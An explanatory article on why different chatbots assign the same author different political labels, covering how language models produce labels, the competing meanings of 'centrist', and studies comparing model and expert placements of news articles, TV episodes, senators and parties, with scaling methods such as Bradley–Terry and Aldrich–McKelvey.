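# Why Chatbots Place the Same Author at Different Points on the Political Spectrum

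## What a chatbot does when it places an author

When asked where a writer stands politically, chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini often give a single label, such as left, centrist or right-leaning. Two chatbots sometimes give the same writer different labels. Researchers have rarely studied how chatbots label columnists or bloggers, so most of the evidence comes from studies of politicians, parties and news outlets.

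Two chatbots could disagree about an American columnist who argues for free trade and gun rights, defends abortion rights, and criticises Republicans and Democrats about equally. One might call the columnist a centrist and the other "right-leaning". One of the chatbots may have misjudged the columnist or have a political bias, but both labels can also be defensible. Understanding why requires some idea of how a chatbot arrives at a label.

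### From predicted text to a political label

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned" as an example. Early in training, the model completes the sentence more or less at random. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, by small amounts, and over millions of sentences "right", "around" and "back" become likely continuations. The finished model consists of these weights and the code that runs them, and it keeps no copies of the texts.

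If the training texts discussed the columnist often, the model's weights make some words more likely than others after the name, and "libertarian" may be one of them. The model has no separate record listing the columnist's political affiliation. If the texts hardly mentioned the columnist, the model can still produce a fluent answer. The choice among plausible continuations is also partly random, which is why, as OpenAI notes, the same question can get different answers. One chatbot could call the columnist centrist on Monday and right-leaning on Tuesday with nothing else changed.

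Training on text prediction alone produces a base model, which is awkward to talk to. Given a question about the columnist, it might continue with four more questions, as if completing a quiz. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the later training that makes a base model more useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and the procedure rewards the kind they prefer. Alignment tuning here means training of this sort that shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. It can affect whether the model gives a political label on request or hedges.

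A chatbot combines a model with other parts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The added parts include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts for its chatbot, Claude. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to these instructions reach the Claude apps but not the API, the channel through which programmers and most researchers send questions to a model. The published text covers only some chats with web search turned off, and Anthropic does not publish the versions used in other chats. Researchers who test Claude through the API are therefore not testing quite the same system that readers use in the app.

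These instructions can directly affect what a chatbot says about the columnist. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) permits the model to decline a one-word answer about a contested figure and give a longer one instead, so a person who insists on "left, centre or right?" may get a paragraph.

Web search and memory are two more sources of difference. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026 as the end of that model's reliable knowledge and lists web search as a feature users can switch on or off. If the columnist changed their mind about tariffs in September, only a chatbot with search turned on is likely to find the change. Memory adds information about the person asking. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that past chats and a user's custom instructions can shape replies, and that remembered details can change the wording of a web search. Two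 people who type the same question about the columnist may therefore trigger different searches.

### Position, placement, lean and favourability

Four things are easy to run together in this subject, and it helps to fix a word for each.

The columnist's *position* is where the columnist stands by a stated yardstick, regardless of where any chatbot places them. Without a yardstick, the columnist has no position in this sense, and any placement is only an impression. The yardstick might be the judgment of a panel of political scientists, or a tally of how the columnist would vote on twenty bills in Congress.

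A *placement* is the point or label a chatbot gives an author, such as "centrist" or "+2 on a scale from −10 to +10".

*Lean* is the political tilt of the chatbot's own answers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) measured it by having models vote on real parliamentary motions. The researchers used the parties' votes to derive a statistical rule that predicts where experts place each party on an economic and a socio-cultural axis, then applied that rule to the models' votes. In every country studied, the models landed close together in the centre-left. This result doesn't show where the models would place anyone else. A left-wing political scientist can recognise a conservative, and a left-leaning chatbot might likewise place the columnist where a neutral panel would.

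*Favourability* is how well a chatbot speaks of somebody. *AI Models Rate ‘Right’ Think Tanks Lower* (Pinto, Gailes and Chew, 2025) reports that AI models rated right-leaning think tanks lower than left-leaning ones for morality, objectivity and quality. Its publisher, the American Enterprise Institute, is a conservative think tank and so has a stake in the matter. The ratings measure favourability, not position on the political spectrum, since a chatbot could call the columnist right-leaning and admirable, or centrist and sloppy.

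### What "centrist" can mean

The columnist's position depends on the yardstick, and the word "centrist" hides at least four of them.

One reference point is the middle of a country's voters. AllSides, an American company that rates the political bias of news outlets and writers, takes a similar approach, aiming for ratings that match the average judgment of all Americans. If the typical American voter wants abortion to be legal, would accept somewhat stricter gun laws, and has no strong feelings about trade, then the columnist is a little to the right of that voter, mainly because of guns. In Britain, where strict gun laws have broad support, the same view on guns would put the columnist much further to the right.

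Another yardstick is the midpoint between the parties. Ad Fontes Media, another American rating company, builds its left–right scale from the policy positions of current elected officials. *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis White Paper* (Otero, 2021) uses the position of each party's leaders as the line between content that "skews" to that side and content that is "hyper-partisan". The columnist agrees with Republican leaders on guns and with Democratic leaders on abortion, so this scale puts the columnist somewhere near the middle. Free trade was long a Republican cause, but then Donald Trump made tariffs one, so a scale tied to current officials would rate the same trade columns differently in 2026 than in 2006.

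Otero also warns that centrism, neutrality and balance are different. An article can score near zero because it argues for a centrist policy, takes no position, or gives competing positions a fair hearing. Criticising both parties is distinct from all three. It shows that a columnist is independent of the parties, but it is weak evidence that the columnist's policies lie between theirs.

Another possible reference point is the midpoint of a questionnaire. The Political Compass, a popular online test, converts agreement with a list of statements into an economic score and a social score, each with zero in the middle. Whoever writes the statements in effect decides where zero falls, and there may be no voter or party there. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five language models on the official English, Spanish and French versions.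 All five scored left of zero on economics in every language, but the wording could affect how far left. Mistral Large, for instance, scored −4.9 in English and −6.6 in Spanish. GPT-3.5 scored on the libertarian side of the social axis in English and Spanish but not in French. These scores describe the models' own lean, but a human respondent's score depends on the wording in the same way. The columnist would probably score right of zero on economics for supporting free trade, and libertarian on social questions for supporting abortion rights. That would make the columnist a "right-libertarian", a third label that neither chatbot used.

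The last meaning is a mix of left and right views that average out. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* describes a formula that can produce this result. The website rates news sources from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), with economic policy and social values counting for 35% each and two measures of how the source reports and comments on the news counting for 15% each. Suppose somebody applied this formula to the columnist, with invented scores. The columnist scores +6 on gun rights and −6 on abortion rights, which average to zero for social values. Support for free trade gives a +4 on economic policy, and the two remaining measures are zero. The total is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, inside the range from −1.9 to +1.9 that the site labels "Least Biased", even though the columnist has strong views on guns and abortion, because those two scores cancel out.

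Political scientists disagree about how many people who score in the middle are centrists and how many hold strong views in opposite directions. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, point out that the two groups can look identical once a researcher averages their answers. With enough questions, researchers can tell them apart. A centrist might oppose both a minimum wage of $20 an hour and a cut to $5, as a position in the middle of a left–right line would predict. No single line predicts the answers of someone with idiosyncratic views. Using surveys of more than 280,000 Americans, they sorted respondents into people whose views fit such a line, people with real views that don't fit it, and people who seemed to answer without paying attention. They concluded that many Americans who mix liberal and conservative answers do hold middling views.

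In *Moderates*, a reply with the same title, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) reject that inference. The earlier model allows people who fit the left–right line to fall anywhere along it, but requires everyone who doesn't fit to share a single pattern of answers. A line passes near more points than a single dot does, so the model assigns too many people to the line. In their simulations, it classified some voters who were conservative in one area and liberal in another as moderates. The objection seems right, but it doesn't settle what share of voters are genuine centrists. The debate is about voters, but it also applies to the columnist, who is moderate on average but not on guns or abortion, and is therefore close to a textbook example of the disputed case.

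A list of typical right-wing views doesn't settle the label either. AllSides says that a source it rates "Lean Right" may moderately favour "at least some" items on a long list, which includes preserving the rights of gun owners and outlawing or restricting abortion. The columnist supports one of these and opposes the other. Two chatbots can both be right about what the columnist believes and still reasonably choose different labels: "right-leaning" if the chatbot follows the list, or "centrist" if it averages the columnist's views or compares them with the two parties.

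Researchers who use models as raters know about this problem and try to prevent it in their prompts. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), a study of political positions in regions with little data, gives the model a written definition of each axis and tells it to follow that definition over its intuition about the short labels when the two conflict. Ordinary users rarely define the axis. They ask whether the columnist is left or right, and the chatbot answers using a standard that nobody has stated.

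### A name, a text, or both

Chatbots also differ in what information they are given. The simplest request contains only a name. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests this kind of request with European political parties. The model sees two party names and chooses the party further to the right. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then turns many such choices into a scale by giving each party a score, so that the chance of the model choosing party A over party B is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the two scores. Over eight election years, the scale built from the answers of one system, JEV, had an average correlation of 0.88 with expert placements, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) did much the same with American federal agencies. Llama 3.3 put the Environmental Protection Agency among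 the most liberal and the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, among the most conservative, and its scores had a correlation of 0.90 with earlier human ratings.

These results are good, but they are for parties and agencies that thousands of documents discuss. A columnist with a modest following is harder to place, and chatbots may not do as well. Given only a name, a chatbot reports something closer to the author's reputation than to a reading of the author's work. If other writers mostly mention the columnist in connection with guns, the chatbot will probably answer "right-leaning".

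Placing a masked text, one without its author's name or other identifying details, is a different task because the evidence is in the words themselves, though a model may still guess what sort of person wrote them. Language models can do this well. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of their use across academic fields, describes a method by Le Mens and Gallego called "ask-and-average", which places political texts on an ideological scale and gives results that match expert surveys and measures based on legislators' votes. Human raters also work with masked material. In AllSides' Blind Bias Surveys, participants rate content without knowing its source. But placing a text does not place its author. A chatbot will probably put the columnist's piece on concealed-carry permits on the right and the piece on abortion clinics on the left. To place the columnist, somebody has to choose which columns to include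 and how to weigh them.

In everyday use, a chatbot usually gets a text and a name together. A reader pastes in an article with its byline, or a web search returns a columnist's work along with other people's descriptions of it. The name can change how the chatbot reads the text, and nobody can tell from a single answer how much came from each. Two chatbots' labels can be compared fairly only if both did the same task, which isn't the case if one knew the columnist by name and the other saw a single unsigned column.

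### Human raters disagree too

People also place the same source at different points on the political spectrum. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank founded in 1938, has a far longer public record than most columnists, yet two well-known rating services label it differently. AllSides' *American Enterprise Institute* page rates it Lean Right, with "low or initial confidence" as of June 2026. Media Bias/Fact Check's *American Enterprise Institute* page, last updated on 14 August 2026, rates it Right, with a score of 6.0.

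AllSides starts its Right category at 3 on a scale that ends at 6, and Media Bias/Fact Check starts its at 5 on a scale that ends at 10. Both cutoffs are halfway between the centre and the extreme, so they alone do not explain the difference. The two services may space their scales differently between those points. They also seem to have weighed different evidence. AllSides says its rating covers only online news coverage unless otherwise noted, and it lists an independent review as the basis. Media Bias/Fact Check cites the institute's policy positions, its treatment of climate science, and donations to Republican candidates. Citing donations seems inconsistent with the site's statement that it scores content and sourcing, "not affiliation".

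Even a single rater's page can contain conflicting ratings. AllSides labels the institute Lean Right, but an older description below that label still lists its rating as "far right", which is not one of the five categories on the company's current scale. A chatbot that searches the web for the institute's politics could pick up either phrase.

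## How far chatbots agree about the same people and texts

Two chatbots can disagree about the order of writers from left to right, or only about their labels. Suppose chatbot A scores three columnists at −4, 1 and 5 on a scale from −10 to +10, while chatbot B scores them at −2, 0 and 2. The order is the same, but if both chatbots call scores of 3 or more "right-leaning", only chatbot A gives the third columnist that label. A disagreement about order is more fundamental, because stretching or shifting the scale can't remove it.

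Researchers have tested whether chatbots agree mostly by using news articles, television programmes, politicians and government agencies. Models generally agree on how to order well-known politicians and agencies from left to right, but they agree much less on the political label for a single news article.

### Labels for news articles

In an early comparison, *Large Language Models' Detection of Political Orientation in Newspapers*, Buscemi and Proverbio (2024) gave 1,000 articles from 40 newspapers in 27 countries to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Gemini Pro and Gemini Pro 1.5, none of which is a current model. They asked the models to rate "the political position of the author" on two scales, one from −10 (economic left) to +10 (economic right) and the other from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). The models saw the body of each article without the author's name and were told to answer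 even when unsure.

The chatbots scored the articles very differently. ChatGPT-4 gave the vast majority zero on both scales. Gemini Pro gave 35% of them −10 on both, the most left-wing and most libertarian score possible, and gave many of the others zero on both. Gemini Pro 1.5 also gave many zeros, but it placed a second group of articles on the authoritarian right. ChatGPT-3.5 spread its scores across much of the grid but leaned towards the centre-left.

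In Buscemi and Proverbio's study, Gemini Pro's average scores put 38 of the 40 newspapers on the libertarian left, while Gemini Pro 1.5's put the vast majority on the authoritarian right. Neither result is plausible, because the researchers classified 15 of the newspapers as right or centre-right and 10 as left or centre-left. The two Geminis were successive versions of the same model, so someone who asked about the same article before and after an upgrade could have got opposite answers.

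The study probably overstates how much the models disagreed about politics. The software that collected the articles selected them by the length of their text and web addresses, not by topic, so some may have had no political content. A model required to place a football report on the political spectrum can only make up a position. No human readers rated the articles, so nobody knows which model's ratings were most accurate. The researchers also didn't report whether the four models ranked the newspapers in a similar order, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the models using the scale differently.

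In a larger test, *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had nine models label 12,000 political news articles as left, centre or right. Each model saw the headline, the text and the same few worked examples. The researchers compared the answers with labels from AllSides. Each label applied to a third of the sample, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 48% of the time.

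| Model | Matches with the reference labels | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.0% | Over-uses centre, but less than most commercial models |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | Over-uses centre, but less than most commercial models |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.0% | Over-uses centre |
| Grok 4 | 42.9% | Over-uses centre |
| Llama 3.1 | 40.8% | Places articles too far right |
| Qwen 3 | 39.6% | Over-uses centre mildly |
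| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.3% | Over-uses centre |
| Phi 4 mini | 35.4% | Over-uses centre mildly |
| Ministral 3 | 33.5% | Over-uses centre mildly |

Percentages like these can mislead, because two raters who both favour one label will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two chatbots each call 80% of articles centrist, 10% left and 10% right. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 66% of the articles. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is only (0.75 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.26.

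The reference labels in this sample are split evenly among three categories, so any model would agree with them one third of the time by chance. Claude's 48% agreement therefore gives a kappa of 0.22. Ministral 3 had a kappa of 0.003, which is about what guessing would produce.

Kennedy and colleagues also calculated kappa between each pair of models. Apart from DeepSeek, the commercial models largely agreed with each other. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 matched the reference labels almost as often as Grok 4 did, but they agreed less with the commercial models and less with each other, so they must have been right about partly different articles. A user who switches between two leading commercial chatbots may therefore see the label change less often than the low accuracy figures suggest, but may see it change more often after switching to a small open model.

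The most common error was using the centre label too often. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training may cause this, but they didn't test it. Llama 3.1 was the exception, tending to place articles further right than their reference labels. The researchers describe this as a left-wing bias, presumably because everything looks further right to somebody on the left. That explanation is possible, but the study didn't measure Llama's own lean, and a model with no lean would make the same error if its threshold for "right" were too low.

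### What the reference labels describe

All of this assumes that the reference labels are correct for each article. The labels come from *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020), which uses 34,737 articles by 73 outlets, downloaded from AllSides. Only 1,080 of the articles (3.11%) have a different label from their outlet, so in practice the labels describe outlets, although the paper presents them as judgments of individual articles.

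Human labels from another collection suggest that outlets are less consistent than that. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) used news articles that a human annotator had labelled one by one. Each publisher leaned to one side but also published many centrist articles. If a right-leaning outlet runs a plain report on a budget vote, its reference label in Kennedy's test is probably "right", so a model that answers "centre" is marked wrong even if most readers would agree with it.

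The word "centre" is also ambiguous. Baly and colleagues say their centre class covers articles with a centrist ideology, not articles that lack political bias, but a model could easily use the word for both. Otero likewise warns against confusing centrism with neutrality when rating news outlets.

The models probably over-use the centre label, but by less than the raw figures suggest, because the reference labels describe outlets rather than individual articles. Claude matched those labels 48% of the time. If every article from a centrist outlet reads as centrist, a reader who judged each article perfectly by its text alone would also match 48% of the labels if 78% of the articles from left and right outlets read as centrist too. That share seems too high for the outlet labels to explain the whole problem.

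People can agree better than this when they share a set of definitions. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), three researchers labeled headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict, using written guidelines and weekly meetings to settle hard cases. The kappa between researchers was 0.65 to 0.68. GPT-5's kappa with the human labels was 0.338, and agreement improved when the prompt included definitions of the labels. The seven labels concerned which side a text was biased against, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a left–right scale, but the results suggest that some of the disagreement among chatbots comes from asking for a label without defining it.

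### Television programmes

A better test is to have people and models rate the same passages. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) did this with American television in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*. Some of the programmes have a named host, which makes them a little more like a columnist's work. The researchers split transcripts into blocks of about 800 words, had GPT-4o score each block from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and averaged the blocks in each episode. They then repeated the scoring on 10,000 episodes, using the same prompt with Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-v3.1.

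The five models agreed closely about which episodes were further left or right, but they used the scale differently. Compared with GPT-4o, Grok gave more extreme scores at both ends, while Gemini and, to a lesser degree, DeepSeek gave scores closer to the middle. Llama's scores were slightly further left throughout. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in the scale and spread of their scores, not in how they order the episodes.

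Differences of this size can still change a label. The researchers count an episode as partisan if it scores below 40 or above 60. On their main measure, built from GPT-4o's scores, Sean Hannity's programme averaged 84.6 and Rachel Maddow's 30.5, so a shift of a few points would not change either label. *Morning Joe* averaged 40.0, exactly at the cutoff. A model that scored everything two points further left would label it liberal, while one that gave scores closer to the middle would label it neutral.

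The models also came close to human judgment. Three trained coders rated 250 of the blocks, and the scores from GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in the coders' average ratings. Scores from Llama and DeepSeek accounted for about 75%. These results look far better than Kennedy's, for at least two reasons. First, the coders rated the passage itself, not the channel it came from. Second, scores of 59 and 61 are close on a scale from 0 to 100 but fall into different categories under a three-way label.

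Averaging probably also increased agreement on episodes. The 10,000 episodes contained 86,131 blocks, an average of about 8.6 each, so one odd score had little effect on an episode's overall score. When a chatbot judges a writer from a single column, there are no other scores to offset an odd one.

Dutta and colleagues' results also show that a single label can describe an outlet badly. More than 90% of Fox News episodes scored as conservative, but only about 55% of MSNBC's and 30% of CNN's scored as liberal, so a "left" label for CNN would be wrong for most of its episodes. Still, none of the three channels reached the 78% centrist material that would fully explain the models' apparent errors in Kennedy's test, though written news may well be less partisan than cable television.

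### Politicians and government agencies

The best evidence that chatbots agree about left-right order comes from politicians. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5 to compare 102 US senators two at a time. They gave it each senator's name, party and state, and asked which of the two was more liberal or, for two Republicans, more conservative. They used pairs because ChatGPT often returned incomplete or inconsistent lists when they asked it to rank the whole Senate. ChatGPT judged each of the 5,151 possible pairs three times.

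The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section. A higher score here means a more conservative person, and the difference between two people's scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the chatbot picks one over the other.

Suppose a chatbot picks Baker as more conservative than Adams three times out of four, and Clark as more conservative than Baker three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 in both cases. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, which here is about 1.1, so if Adams's score is 0, Baker's is 1.1 and Clark's is 2.2. Since e^2.2 is about 9, the odds for Clark over Adams should be 9 to 1, and the chatbot should pick Clark nine times out of ten. If it picks Clark only six times out of ten, no three scores fit all the answers exactly, and the scores used are the ones that make the answers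 as a whole most likely. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

The zero point is arbitrary, because only the differences between scores matter, and adding 5 to all three leaves those unchanged. A Bradley–Terry scale can show that Clark is to the right of Baker, and by how much, but it can't show whether either is a centrist. Studies that use the method can therefore find excellent agreement about order without testing agreement about labels.

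Wu and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scale with DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure that places members of Congress by how they vote. The correlation was 0.967, but most of that comes from telling Democrats from Republicans, which the prompt made easy by naming the party. The correlation was 0.838 among Democrats alone and 0.649 among Republicans alone. Columnists rarely have a party label, so these lower figures are a better guide to how well a chatbot might order them.

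On average, a senator's rank on ChatGPT's scale differed from their rank on the voting scale by about eight places, but some moved much further. Mitch McConnell was the 38th most conservative senator by votes and the second most conservative according to ChatGPT. Chuck Grassley went from 48th to eighth. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's scores reflect senators' public stances on Donald Trump and his nominees, which votes capture less well. If so, neither scale is wrong about McConnell, because they measure different things, and ChatGPT's was closer to reputation. Its scores also had a correlation of 0.941 with a scale built from the judgments of political activists.

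The senators' positions on the scale changed sensibly with the issue. Bernie Sanders was the most liberal senator overall but only in the middle of the Democrats on gun control. On abortion, ChatGPT's answers put the Republicans Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski among the Democrats. The columnist from the previous section, who supports both gun rights and abortion rights, would presumably also have quite different positions on these two scales. A chatbot that gives the columnist a one-word label has to combine those positions somehow.

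*Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (O'Hagan and Schein, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 for numbers directly, giving it a list of senators from an earlier Congress to score on a left–right scale. The average scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.97 overall, 0.83 among Democrats and 0.72 among Republicans. But when the researchers changed the order of the names, the model's scores varied much more than its ranking of the senators. The scores sometimes ran from −5 to +5 and sometimes from −10 to +10, so the researchers had to convert each run to a common scale before averaging. A senator with a score of +4 would be near the far right in one run and less than halfway there in another.

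Neither of these studies compared several chatbots. The best source for such a comparison is *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, the study of 123 federal agencies from the previous section. It used the Bradley–Terry method with three models from different companies: Llama 3.3, Mistral Small 3 and Phi-4. Each model judged all 7,503 pairs of agencies three times. The correlations between the models' scales were 0.87, 0.89 and 0.92.

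However, models can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. Mistral and Phi-4 had the highest correlation with each other, at 0.92, but their correlations with a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives were 0.80 and 0.82. Llama agreed slightly less with those two models, but its correlation with the survey was higher, at 0.90. Two models can make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar texts, or they can both reflect changes since 2014 that the survey missed. Either way, matching labels for a columnist are weaker evidence when they come from two chatbots than when they come from two independent experts.

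Systems can also differ on order. *JEV versus LLMs* compared JEV's scale of European parties with one that Di Leo and colleagues had built with a language model. JEV's scale matched expert placements more closely in all eight election years, by 0.09 to 0.15. The samples ranged from 112 to 362 parties, many much less famous than a US senator.

### Knowing the order but not the level

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, directly compared how well models order parties with how well they label them. They asked seven models how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised ten policy issues. The correct answers came from the Manifesto Project, whose coders record what share of a party's manifesto deals with each issue. For some questions, a model had to compare four parties and name the one that emphasised an issue most. For others, it had to place a single party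 at one of four levels, from "not a stated priority" to "core priority".

The models were right on 58.1% of the comparisons, while always naming the same party would have been right on 22.2%. They were right on only 22.4% of the single placements, below the 37.9% that always answering "not a stated priority" would have achieved. They mostly erred by rating issues too high, choosing moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases when the true figure was 33.7%.

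Yet the models often put the parties in the right order even when they placed them at the wrong levels. When Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the levels each model had assigned, the top or bottom party was correct about as often as when they asked the model for a comparison directly. When they put the correct levels in the prompt, accuracy on single placements rose to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale.

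Their explanation is that people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but hardly ever write what percentage of a manifesto deals with welfare. This seems plausible. If so, the gap between order and level is probably smaller when a model places a politician or a famous columnist politically, because journalists call such people "centrist" or "right-wing" all the time and the model has many more labels to draw on. The gap could be just as large for a writer whom others have compared with better-known columnists but seldom labelled.

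The models also differed in how often they answered. The prompt encouraged them to decline when they lacked knowledge of a party's platform. Claude Sonnet declined 54.2% of the single placements, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined none. Their accuracy across all questions was similar, at 20.8% and 25.5%. Comparing only the answers they gave would miss the difference in how often they declined.

### From politicians and articles to authors

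This evidence is about politicians, agencies and news, so any conclusion about authors in the ordinary sense is an inference from it. A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which several chatbots placed columnists, pundits or academics on the political spectrum. The search didn't cover bloggers or novelists.

Chatbots will probably agree reasonably well about which of two widely discussed columnists is further left. They will likely agree less than they do about senators, who have parties, voting records and much more press coverage. Agreement should be weakest for writers whose politics are similar, such as two moderate conservatives. The figures for senators within one party support this.

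The over-use of the centre label may be less of a problem with opinion columns than with news reports, because columnists usually argue for something. Kennedy and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They also had models write deliberately slanted summaries of news articles, which Gemini 3 Pro then labelled. Gemini labelled 95% of Grok 4's left-slanted summaries as left and 83% of its right-slanted summaries as right. For GPT-5's summaries, the figures were 89% and 61%. A wrong label may have been due to either the writing model or Gemini, but openly slanted text was clearly easier to label than ordinary news.

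A columnist's employer is a poor substitute for the columnist's own work when judging their politics. According to AllSides' *Media Bias*, the company sometimes rates an outlet's news and opinion content separately, and a single opinion section can include writers who disagree about almost everything. A test that gave each columnist their outlet's label would have the same main weakness as Kennedy's reference labels, but to a greater degree.

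Placing an author from their texts should work better with many texts than with one. O'Hagan and Schein had GPT-3.5 score up to 250 tweets by each senator, then compared the average with the score it had given the senator's name. With their best prompt, which told the model to set aside non-political tweets and explain its reasoning, the correlation was 0.94. It was lower within each party, and for Republicans the scores matched only when the prompt asked for reasoning. So a chatbot can place people similarly by name and by text, at least when they are as well known as senators.

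Little-known writers are the hardest for chatbots to place. Attia and Chudziak left minor parties out of their test because a pilot had shown that the models' knowledge of them was limited and unreliable, however the question was phrased. If that is true of parties that run in national elections, it is probably true of most bloggers. When asked about a blogger by name, some chatbots may decline to answer, and others may confidently give a label based on very little information.

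## Why the same ordering can produce different labels

Two chatbots can put authors in the same order and still label them differently, as the earlier example of three columnists showed. A simple equation separates an author's position from the way a chatbot reports it:

r_ij = a_j + b_j x_i + e_ij

Here x_i is the position of author i, with higher numbers further right, and r_ij is the rating chatbot j gives that author. The shift, a_j, is the rating the chatbot would give an author at position zero if it made no error. The stretch, b_j, is how much the rating changes when the position increases by one unit. The error, e_ij, covers everything else, such as a misjudgement of this particular author or random variation between answers. Each chatbot also has cut points, the ratings at which it switches from one label to the next.

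The equation only describes a pattern in the answers. It doesn't assume that a chatbot calculates a number before it answers "centrist".

### Four authors and two chatbots

Suppose four authors stand at −1.2, 0, 0.6 and 1.5. Chatbot A has no shift and a stretch of 0.5, so it halves every position. Chatbot B has a shift of 0.2 and a stretch of 1, so it adds 0.2 to every position. Both call ratings below −0.5 "left" and ratings above 0.5 "right-leaning", and neither makes any errors.

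| Author | Position | A's rating | A's label | B's rating | B's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.2 | −0.6 | Left | −1.0 | Left |
| Second | 0 | 0 | Centrist | 0.2 | Centrist |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.3 | Centrist | 0.8 | Right-leaning |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 0.75 | Right-leaning | 1.7 | Right-leaning |

Both chatbots put the authors in the same order, and the correlation between their ratings is 1. But A calls the third author centrist, while B calls the same author right-leaning. Anyone who knew each chatbot's shift and stretch could recover the author's position by subtracting the shift from the rating and dividing by the stretch. For A that gives (0.3 − 0) / 0.5 = 0.6, and for B it gives (0.8 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.6.

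The cut points determine which authors the two chatbots label differently. A calls authors between −1 and 1 centrist, while B uses that label only between −0.7 and 0.3. They therefore disagree about authors between 0.3 and 1, and about those between −1 and −0.7, whom A calls centrist and B calls left.

A uses the centre label more than B, although it is no more cautious and its estimates of the authors' positions are no less accurate. A small stretch could likewise be the only cause of over-use of the centre label. The labels aren't enough to tell whether it is, because a chatbot with a stretch of 1 and cut points at −1 and 1 would give exactly the same labels as A.

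Errors are most likely to change a label when an author is near a cut point. If each chatbot's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, A would call the third author right-leaning about 16% of the time, and B would call the same author centrist about 7% of the time. Both chatbots would almost never change the first author's label from left-leaning to right-leaning.

### The same problem in surveys

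Political scientists encountered this problem long before chatbots existed. Surveys often ask people to place candidates or parties on a numbered scale from left to right, and people who see them similarly can still choose different numbers. Researchers call this differential item functioning.

*A Method of Scaling* (Aldrich and McKelvey, 1977) introduced a widely used correction and applied it to the American presidential elections of 1968 and 1972. It assumes that each candidate has a true position and that a survey answer departs from it in two steps. The respondent first perceives the position with random error, then shifts and stretches that perceived position when answering the survey.

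Swatton (2023), in *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling*, sets out the mathematics. The model runs in the opposite direction from the equation above, starting with the rating and working back to the position. With the same symbols for ratings and positions, it is:

c_j + w_j r_ij = x_i + u_ij

For chatbot A, c is 0 and w is 2, since doubling its ratings recovers the positions. For chatbot B, c is −0.2 and w is 1. The error, u_ij, is now part of the perceived position, so a large stretch also magnifies a chatbot's errors. The model assumes that errors average zero, vary by the same amount for every rater and author, and are unrelated to each other.

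The positions, shifts and stretches are all unknown, so the method estimates them together. For any proposed set of positions, it finds the c and w that bring each rater's answers as close as possible to those positions, then adds up the squares of the remaining gaps. It chooses the positions with the smallest total. Placing everybody at the same point would leave no gaps, so the method rules this out by fixing the average position at zero and the spread at a set value. Linear algebra then gives the solution directly, as an eigenvector of a matrix built from the ratings.

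Swatton shows that the method needs at least three authors. With only two, shifting and stretching the scale can turn any two different ratings into any two positions, so the ratings give no evidence for one pair of positions over another. The standard software still returns positions of 0 and 1 in this case, but they are meaningless. Somebody who asks two chatbots about a single columnist therefore can't use those two answers to correct for differences in how the chatbots use the scale.

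Even with enough authors, the result is only relative. Suppose the method sets the spread to a standard deviation of 1. For the four authors above, it puts the third at 0.38, whichever chatbot's ratings it uses. It puts the second at −0.23, even though that author's position is exactly 0, because zero now means the average of these four people. The corrected ratings match across chatbots, but they don't show who is a centrist. To determine that, researchers need anchors, which are authors whom every chatbot rates and whose positions the researchers know from another source.

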